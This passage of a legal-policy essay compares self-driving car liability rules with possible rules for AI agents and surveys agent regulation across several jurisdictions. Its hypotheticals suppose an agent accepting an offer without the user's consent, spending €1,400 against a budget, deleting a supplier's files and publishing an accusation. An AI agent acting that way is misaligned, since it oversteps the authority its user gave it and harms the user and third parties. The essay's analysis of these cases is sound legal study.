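These bans may not prevent people from getting a similar result through company law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some American statutes allow a limited liability company to exist without human members while its internal agreement ties its actions to software. The company would be the legal person, and the agent would make the company's decisions. Even if he is wrong, a human owner can set up a company with almost no money and let it run an agent. To protect the shop in that case, the law would have to make the owner pay or require the company to hold insurance.

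## Learning from cars that hand control back and forth

A driver can let her car steer itself along a motorway and take the wheel again at the exit. If the car crashes, a court has to decide who was responsible at that moment. Legislators have written more detailed rules for shared control of cars than for any other software that acts for people. The most comprehensive are in the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which sets out who is responsible for the driving at each stage of a journey.

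### How the British Act divides a journey

The transport minister may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with its equipment in control and without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. The minister judges this for particular places and conditions, so a car may qualify on motorways but not in city streets. The authorisation lists each self-driving feature, how it switches on and off, and whether it needs a person in the car. It must always be possible to establish which feature is on.

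Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company listed on a public register. The company must be reputable, solvent and competent, and must keep the car up to the standard it passed. If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement.

While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" rather than the driver in the usual sense. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*, published in December 2025, explains that she must hold a licence and stay sober, awake and in her seat. She need not watch the road, and she may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car needs her, but not her phone.

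The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, even if it runs a red light or kills someone. She is still responsible for unpaid tolls, for where she leaves the car, and for setting off in a car that is obviously dangerous. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make the self-driving feature work where it should not.

When the car needs her to drive, it issues a "transition demand", which she must be able to perceive and which must give her enough time to take over. The car must keep driving safely while it waits, and must deal with the situation safely if she never responds. The Act does not specify how many seconds she must be given. A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems requires at least ten, after which the car brings itself to a stop if she has not taken over. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 313 metres in ten seconds.

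Suppose that at 9:00:00 the car demands that the user-in-charge take over within ten seconds. If it runs a red light at 9:00:06, she is immune. If she has not responded and it runs the light at 9:00:14, she is responsible, unless the car failed in its duty to deal safely with her lack of response. If she takes over at 9:00:08 and cannot avoid a collision that the car's earlier driving led to, she remains immune as long as she then drives as a careful person would. To use the immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time had not run out, which will be difficult without the car's records.

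The immunity covers offences but not compensation, which falls under a 2018 Act that makes the insurer pay the victim of a self-driving car first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. For cars that need nobody in the driver's seat, the 2024 Act provides for licensed operators, companies that must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Using such a car without a licensed operator is an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

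### A detailed law that is mostly not in force

No user-in-charge has yet relied on this immunity, because most of the Act still needs further regulations to take effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the part on permits for taxi-like and bus-like services largely took effect on 15 May 2026. The Department for Transport expects the full Act to apply from the second half of 2027.

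London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber and the British company Wayve, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private hire licences rather than the new permits. These licences require a licensed driver to sit at the wheel and stay legally responsible throughout. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that nobody had yet launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe.

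The handover is the part of the Act most useful for AI agents, but it is also among the least finished. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* leaves it out of the draft safety principles and assigns it to later rules. The government has also asked the public whether it should set a minimum time for the handover at all. The Act's design is therefore well developed but not yet shown to work.

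### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 for cars that still have a driver, and again in 2021 for cars without one. Under the 2017 rules, the driver may turn her attention away from the road, but must take over when the car prompts her to or when obvious circumstances show that she should. If the road ahead is flooded and the car has not detected it, a German driver who sees the water must take over. In the same situation, a British user-in-charge would be immune from prosecution until the car had prompted her to take over and the time allowed for doing so had run out.

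The German rule probably prevents some accidents, but it makes the boundary less certain, because a court must decide afterwards what was obvious to a driver who was allowed to look away.

German law requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, who must be a human being, not a company. The supervisor can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a fallen tree, it must put itself in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. It must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

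This arrangement resembles an office full of AI agents more closely than the British driver's seat does. The supervisor does not watch every journey, and because the vehicle is already in a safe state when it contacts her, a slow answer causes a delay rather than a crash. She also does not carry the whole financial risk, because the vehicle's keeper must pay for harm without proof of fault, up to €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage, and the compulsory insurance must cover her too.

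### Assistance and automation in China

China's top court distinguishes driver assistance from self-driving. In February 2026 it published a guiding case, which courts nationwide are supposed to follow, on the criminal responsibility of people who use driver assistance. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that users remain liable even if they leave the driver's seat. ECNS's *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (2026) reports that some drivers had fitted devices that fool the car's attention monitoring.

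The court's September opinion on AI disputes covers compensation for accidents involving self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance, and distinguishes between the two. It also includes a rule for accidents caused by both a vehicle defect and the driver's fault, according to Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026). *People's Court Daily* reports that the opinion calls for punishing people who cause harm by evading driver-assistance monitoring.

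A driver's criminal responsibility for failing to watch the road therefore need not rule out a claim against the manufacturer, because a defect in the car can also have contributed to the crash. An American jury divided responsibility in a similar way without a special rule for doing so.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

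On paper, Autopilot was only an assistance system, and Tesla's instructions told drivers to stay attentive. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had led them to expect too much from it. The pre-trial ruling mentions a 2016 promotional video, later found to have been staged, which said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

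On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set the victims' compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

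Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, according to Electrek.

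Tesla has settled other Autopilot cases before they reached a jury, including one over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023. The judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) ("Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 2023 Autopilot crash, avoiding jury trial").

The Miami jury could divide responsibility between the driver and the company. It could consider what McGee did, what Tesla's system allowed him to do, and what Tesla had led him to believe. That seems fairer than making either pay for everything, but nobody could have predicted the 33% figure on the day of the crash, and the case is still running more than seven years later.

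Britain is trying to prevent such confusion by regulating advertising. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "drive itself" to market cars to British users unless the government has listed or authorised those cars as self-driving. "Autopilot" is not a protected word, but the Act also has a broader offence of misleading people into thinking that a car can drive itself. A company creates much the same confusion when it advertises an AI agent as running your household while you sleep but tells you in its terms to check every order.

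### What carries over to software agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes applying the British model to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users bear most of the liability at the first two levels, some of it moves to developers at the next two, and developers bear more at the fifth.

The direction is sensible, but the brief makes the Act look more gradual than it is. A car either passes the self-driving test or fails it, and a feature is either on or off. If an agent at level three caused harm, a court would have to divide the blame between its user and its developer afterwards, roughly as with McGee and Tesla. The levels also grade the whole agent instead of its separate actions. The recorded switch from one state to the other is the part worth copying.

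An agent's log would therefore show, for each act, whether Ana decided, whether she had authorised it in advance, or whether the agent acted alone. German law already requires cars with automated driving functions to store the time and place of each change of control and each request to take over. Such records need protection from the company as well as the user. In the Miami case, Tesla said it could not find important crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer.

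Making a named company responsible would work for agents too. The shop that lost €3,000 could look up Ana's agent in a register and find one company to approach, without first working out whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it. The company could then claim against its supplier. But a register would be harder to enforce for agents than for cars, because anyone can run free agent software at home, whereas the British government can keep an unauthorised car from being used as self-driving.

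Other parts of the model depend on features specific to driving. Driving is a single task, governed by traffic laws and a familiar standard, that of the careful and competent driver. An agent told to "get my money back" has no such standard to meet. A regulator could perhaps test an agent that only reorders groceries, but could say little in advance about one that does whatever its user asks.

The law can require a car's user-in-charge to be awake and in her seat, but an AI agent's user has no fixed place to be. Ana may be on a plane when her agent needs her input, and an office agent may work for twelve people, any of whom could answer. The time limits also differ. An agent can often wait until the next day for an answer, but it can also finish a purchase before anyone has read the notification, so it has to ask before it acts.

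Insurance is easy to enforce for cars because each car has a number plate and needs its own policy. It would be harder to enforce for AI agents because someone can copy an agent a thousand times in an afternoon.

### A takeover request with legal effect

Suppose the shop's offer to Ana of a €50 voucher for dropping her refund claim is open until 18:00. At 10:00 her agent sends her a takeover request, telling her that accepting would end a claim worth up to €1,400, that the offer expires at 18:00, and that the agent will not accept it unless she agrees. The table compares the British rule for cars with a rule a legislature could adopt for agents.

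| Situation | Car, under the British Act | Agent, under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user still has time to answer | She is immune from driving offences | The company answers for anything the agent does about the offer |
| Her time runs out | Responsibility returns to her | Responsibility stays with the company, and the agent must let the offer lapse |
| She takes over | She answers for her own driving | She answers for her own decision |
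| An earlier act by the software causes harm later | She is immune if she then drove carefully | The company answers, unless she had authorised that act |
| They disagree about what happened | She has to prove that she was still immune | The company has to prove that she received the request and accepted |

If the agent accepts the voucher at 15:00 without her answer, the company owes Ana up to €1,350, the difference between her claim and the voucher. If she accepts it herself at 16:00, she bears the loss. If the request had said only "Accept €50 from the shop?", her answer should not count, because she would not have known what she was giving up.

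The proposed rule differs from the Act in what happens when the person doesn't respond. A person in the driver's seat has agreed to be ready to take over, and a moving car must act within seconds. Ana hasn't agreed to be ready, and refusing the voucher by default costs her at most €50. For a task where delay would be more harmful, such as renewing an insurance policy that expires at midnight, she could choose a different default when she sets up the agent.

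Users have little reason to ignore every request and leave the company responsible, as providers might object, because a user who never answers gets nothing done and bears the loss from a missed offer herself. A company is more likely to abuse the system by sending fifty requests a day to move responsibility onto a user who approves them without reading. A takeover request should therefore have legal effect only for a decision that the user could reasonably be expected to make herself, and never for a fault in the software that only the company can repair.

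## Comparing the rules across jurisdictions

A legislature could adopt such a takeover rule only for its own country, but an AI agent can work in several countries in one afternoon. Suppose a company in Singapore has one agent screen 1,000 job applications a month for each of its offices in Berlin, London and San Francisco. The agent does the same work for all three offices, but the company faces a detailed statute in Germany, general laws and regulators' guidance in Britain, a mixture of state and federal rules in California, and mostly official advice in Singapore.

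### The European Union

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers that the Act already covers them, though it calls its view preliminary because the technology is changing quickly. A company's duties depend on its role and on what the agent is for.

Ana is not a deployer, because the Act leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that offers her the shopping agent is a provider. A company counts as the provider if it puts the system on the market under its own name, even if somebody else developed it. The company that built the model inside the agent has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, such as giving technical information to the companies that build on it. If the model is autonomous enough or good enough at using tools, the Commission may class it as a "systemic risk", and its provider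 must then also manage the risks of its use in agents.

An employer can take on a provider's duties without writing any code. If it buys a general office agent and uses it to rank job applicants, it may have changed the agent's intended purpose in a way that makes the agent high-risk, and the Act then treats the employer as the provider. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), providers of high-risk systems need risk and quality management, control over training data, technical documentation, monitoring after release, and an entry in a public EU database. An employer that bought the agent for office work is unlikely to have any of these.

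An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine. More often, it is high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the listed areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The intended purpose includes any use the provider advertises, so a company that advertises an agent as a recruiter cannot avoid the rules by disclaiming that use in its terms.

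A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. An agent that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that scores each applicant would not, since the exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

The European Commission tried to clarify these boundaries in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which contain over 130 pages of examples. The draft treats several agents that work towards one high-risk decision as a single system. The company in Singapore therefore could not avoid the rules by having one agent read the CVs, another score them and a third write the rejections. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret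 the Act with final authority. But national regulators will probably follow them.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were largely due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish technical standards. A company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the Act.

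The delay does not affect the AI Act's list of banned practices, which has applied since February 2025. Article 22 of the GDPR also still applies, so the company already has to be careful about letting the agent reject Berlin applicants on its own. Being based in Singapore does not exempt the company from the AI Act, which also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their system or its output.

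Regulating by use works well for the screening agent, whose job is clear in advance, but less well for a general agent whose user gives it a different job each day. The same software could fall outside the high-risk rules when it buys detergent for Ana and within them when her employer asks it to assess her performance. The Act also gives little protection to a household whose agent spends too much, because shopping is not on the high-risk list.

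### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its regulators apply the laws they already enforce and coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum's members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law; the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA); the ICO; and the communications regulator, Ofcom.

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper published in March, states that when an organisation deploys an agent, the agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". The regulators said the paper was for discussion and did not represent policy. On 30 October they published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal agents.

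The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) had already given businesses more practical advice. Under this guidance, a business that deals with customers through an AI agent is responsible for the agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. For consumer law, this resolves most of the debate about whether software resembles an employee. If a shop's agent refuses refunds that the shop's extended returns policy allows, the shop is responsible for the refusals.

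The CMA expects businesses to train and test their agents, correct problems quickly, and tell customers they are dealing with software if this might affect their decisions. It also wants a "human in the loop", meaning someone with suitable experience who regularly checks the agent's work. The ICO's test for decisions about people is stricter, because spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement. A shop could therefore satisfy the CMA by reviewing a sample of its agent's refunds, but the company in Singapore could not use a sample to show that a human had decided on its London applicants.

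The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law, or €100 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. The same company would face a maximum of €30 million for most breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The fines punish different things, but a country without an AI statute can still have a strong deterrent.

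The March guidance covers agents that businesses use to deal with their customers. The CMA (2026) addressed agents that consumers use for themselves in a statement on 24 November, the day Meta launched Muse in Britain. It made suppliers responsible for explaining an agent's risks and limits when people sign up and while they use it. Consumers must be able to easily control what the agent can access and how much it does without asking, and the terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms for Muse after the CMA contacted it, which suggests that a regulator can sometimes use general consumer law to get results before anyone has suffered a loss.

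This would help Ana more than the AI Act would. If her provider advertised an agent that "never goes over your budget" but let it spend €1,400, the CMA could treat the advertisement as misleading. But the CMA mostly acts for consumers as a group, so Ana might still have to seek a refund herself.

A drawback of the British method is that one agent can concern several regulators at once. The DRCF gives the example of a retail assistant that raises questions of data protection, network security, finance, online safety and consumer law. *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that some technology companies may also come under the FCA for the first time. A company that launches an agent today has to guess who counts as the "controller", the party responsible for personal data, when the agent handles it. This was one of the matters on which the ICO collected evidence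 until 20 November (Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

The foresight paper also grades agents on a five-level scale: "tool", "assistant", "operator", "collaborator" and "autonomous actor". It cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, but in that paper the operator is a user, whereas in the regulators' scale it is an agent that completes a limited task by itself once the user has authorised it. A contract that refers to an "operator-level agent" should therefore specify which scale applies. The regulators recommend clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person, but leave companies to set them.

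### The United States

Congress has not passed a statute on AI agents, so American companies have to apply general laws on contracts, payments, discrimination and negligence, many of which differ between states. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI.

The federal government's most specific work on agents is technical. In January 2026, NIST asked for information on how to secure agents, and in February it started an initiative on standards for them. NIST's concept paper on agent identity covers questions such as how an agent should prove that someone delegated authority to it and how to link its actions to that person. The resulting standards will be voluntary, but they could gain some legal force indirectly. A court may treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful company would do, and a bank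 can require it by contract.

States have gone further, but mostly on particular problems. Illinois restricts AI in therapy, and California's AB 316 prevents defendants from using the software's autonomy as a defense. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. A company's duties can depend heavily on where its office is. For its San Francisco applicants, the company must comply with California's rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. If the office were in New York City, a local law would require an independent bias audit of the screening software each year.

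The federal government and the states disagree about who should make these rules. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. The order cannot undo a state law, which takes action by Congress, a court or the state.

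Supporters of pre-emption argue that a small company cannot keep track of fifty sets of rules, which is a reasonable concern if its agent shops in every state. But this supports replacing state rules with a federal one much more strongly than it supports removing them. If Congress overrode only laws that single out AI, AB 316 might disappear while ordinary negligence law stayed in place. The shop that Ana's agent accused could then still sue, but it would again have to answer the argument that the agent acted by itself. A company should follow the state laws until a court or legislature sets them aside.

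### Singapore and its neighbours

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. It is voluntary and has four parts:

1. **Assess and limit the risks beforehand.** The organisation chooses suitable tasks and restricts the agent's access to tools and data.
2. **Make people meaningfully accountable.** It divides responsibility among its own staff and its suppliers, and decides when the agent needs human approval.
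3. **Use technical controls and procedures.** It tests the agent before release, introduces it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
4. **Enable users to act responsibly.** It tells users what the agent can do, and trains those who work with it.

The framework suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and deleting data, and warns that people may approve requests too readily. Someone about to set up an agent will probably find it more useful than the AI Act, because it covers the steps in the order they would take them. Following it, Ana's provider would have capped the card before considering the approval screen.

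But an injured person cannot sue someone for ignoring a voluntary framework. Singapore's courts would decide Ana's case under ordinary contract and tort law, as they did in *Quoine*, a case about an error in automated trading. The framework might help her show what a careful provider would have done.

In June 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a model framework that sorts AI systems by whether a person makes the decision, supervises the system and intervenes when necessary, or leaves the decision to the software. These categories resemble the mainland's three classes, which came almost two years later. Under the framework, an organisation should choose among them according to risk, which the mainland's Opinions do not specify. The commissioner wrote the framework for organisations that buy AI systems and use them with personal data, so it offers no guidance on how a household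 should limit a shopping agent.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a binding statute that took effect on 22 January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and lending. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country whom the authorities can contact. This requirement would also be useful for agents whose provider is hard to find. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly €17,000 to €20,000), much smaller than the European and British ones. Japan's AI law of 2025 has no fines and relies on companies to cooperate with the government.

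### Which country's law applies

A company can often choose the law that governs its contracts with other businesses, but not the regulations it has to obey. The AI Act, data protection law and financial regulation each define their own scope, and a contract clause choosing Singapore law does not change it.

Suppose Ana lives in Germany, the shop that sold her the coffee machine is Dutch, and a Californian company runs her agent. Consumer contracts, harm and data protection each follow a separate rule.

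**Consumer contracts.** Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a consumer keeps the mandatory protections of her home country's law if the business directs its activities there. The Dutch shop does this if, for example, it advertises delivery to Germany on a German-language site. The Californian company can choose Californian law in its terms, but if it markets the agent in Germany, Ana keeps her German rights against unfair terms.

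A website does not count as directed at Germans merely because they can open it. People seldom buy from a foreign shop without noticing, but an agent that searches the whole internet for the lowest price may do so often. If Ana's agent buys from an Ohio seller that does not target Europe, she could lose her 14-day right to return the goods. She can avoid this by limiting her agent to shops that sell to customers in her country.

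Rome I also does not cover whether an agent can bind a principal to a third party. If a court applied agency law to the software by analogy, it would need a national rule to decide which country's agency law applies. Such rules can depend on where the agent lives or does business, which makes little sense for a program.

**Harm to others.** Under the Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually applies. If Ana's agent deleted a Dutch supplier's files in the Netherlands, Dutch law would decide who pays. But the regulation excludes defamation, so a German court would probably use a German rule for the accusation. That rule applies the law of the place where the person responsible acted, unless the victim chooses the law of the place where the harm occurred. The person responsible could be held to have acted at Ana's flat, at the Californian company or where the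 server sent the post, so the shop would do better to choose Dutch law. Britain kept both regulations, with some changes, when it left the EU, and also has its own rule for defamation. American courts use state rules, many of which apply the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute.

**Data protection.** The GDPR applies to companies with an establishment in the EU and to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The Californian company therefore has to comply when it offers Ana its agent, wherever it stores her data.

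The company in Singapore has to satisfy several regimes, and can do so with one worldwide procedure or with separate ones. If a recruiter needs four minutes to review an application properly, reviewing all 1,000 Berlin applications takes about 67 hours a month, and including London and San Francisco brings the total to 200. Britain allows the company to automate most of these decisions if it provides the required safeguards, and California allows automation with notices and, in many cases, a right to opt out. Separate procedures could therefore save up to 133 hours a month, minus the time spent on safeguards and requests for review. But the company would then treat applicants for the same kind of job differently, which it might find hard to explain.

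### Whether China leads and the West lags

Singapore published its national framework for AI agents three and a half months before China issued its Opinions in May 2026, so Nair was wrong to describe the Opinions as the world's first. Excluding voluntary guidance would not make the description correct, because the Opinions are not binding either.

A better argument for China's lead is that its national policy applies the three classes of decision to every kind of agent. European legislators instead decide whether a use is dangerous enough to regulate, and American states have dealt with particular professions and decisions. Neither approach specifies which choices the provider of an ordinary shopping agent should leave to its customers. The CMA's statement on Muse comes closer, because it requires suppliers to give consumers control over the agent's autonomy, but it does not classify decisions.

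On the opposing view, general law already covers agents, so countries without special rules have not fallen behind. All four British regulators say existing law applies to agents, and the evidence from disputes mostly supports them. Without any law on AI agents, courts held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot and considered Amazon's dispute with Perplexity under an old hacking statute. Even in China, Ana would use ordinary consumer law to return the machine, and the shop would use the Civil Code to seek compensation for the accusation.

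But a rule that covers agents may still not give a predictable answer. American debit card law covers Ana's payment, for example, but if a web page misled the agent, she could lose $50 or $1,400. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), the DRCF itself said in an April blog post that agents are outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop the models. In Ana's case, too, the company that built the model would probably not pay for the accusation.

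The claim that the West lags is therefore mostly wrong about compensation, since Europe has more developed refund rights and the new product liability rules. It is more accurate about agent design, because providers in Berlin or San Francisco get little official guidance on when a shopping agent should stop and ask. China has identified that problem but hasn't solved it. Providers can already use China's three classes and Singapore's advice on controls, but they will still need local law to determine who must pay compensation.

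### The regimes side by side

The table compares the main regimes as of early December 2026. "First in line" means the party an injured person would usually pursue first, which is often not the party that ultimately pays. In several places, the guidance is voluntary but the general law behind it is binding.

| Jurisdiction | Who sorts the decisions | Human involvement required | First in line for liability | Binding? |
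|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The Opinions name three classes but do not say who sorts, so in practice the company offering the agent | The Opinions promise users final authority, and other rules reserve some decisions | Whoever was at fault, or the producer if a product was defective | The Opinions are not, but civil law is |
| EU | Legislators list the high-risk uses, and providers and deployers sort the rest | Oversight of high-risk systems from December 2027, and limits on solely automated decisions already | The user for a purchase, the manufacturer for a defective product, otherwise whoever was at fault | Yes, though the Commission's guidelines are not |
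| UK | The deployer, with advice from regulators | For significant decisions about people, a meaningful review or a right to ask for one | The business that uses the agent with its customers, or the user for her own purchases | Statutes are, but the CMA's guidance is not |
| United States | Mostly the deployer, with some decisions reserved by state law | Depends on the state and the type of decision | The user for a purchase, and whoever was negligent for harm to others | State and federal laws are, but NIST's standards are not |
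| Singapore | The deployer | The framework recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions | The user or deployer, under ordinary contract and tort law | The framework is not, but general law is |
| Hong Kong | The organisation, according to risk | The model framework recommends more human control as risk rises | The user or deployer, under ordinary contract and tort law | The framework is not, but privacy law is |
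| South Korea | Legislators define high-impact uses, and companies sort the rest | Oversight of high-impact systems | Whoever was at fault, under general civil law | Yes, with low fines |
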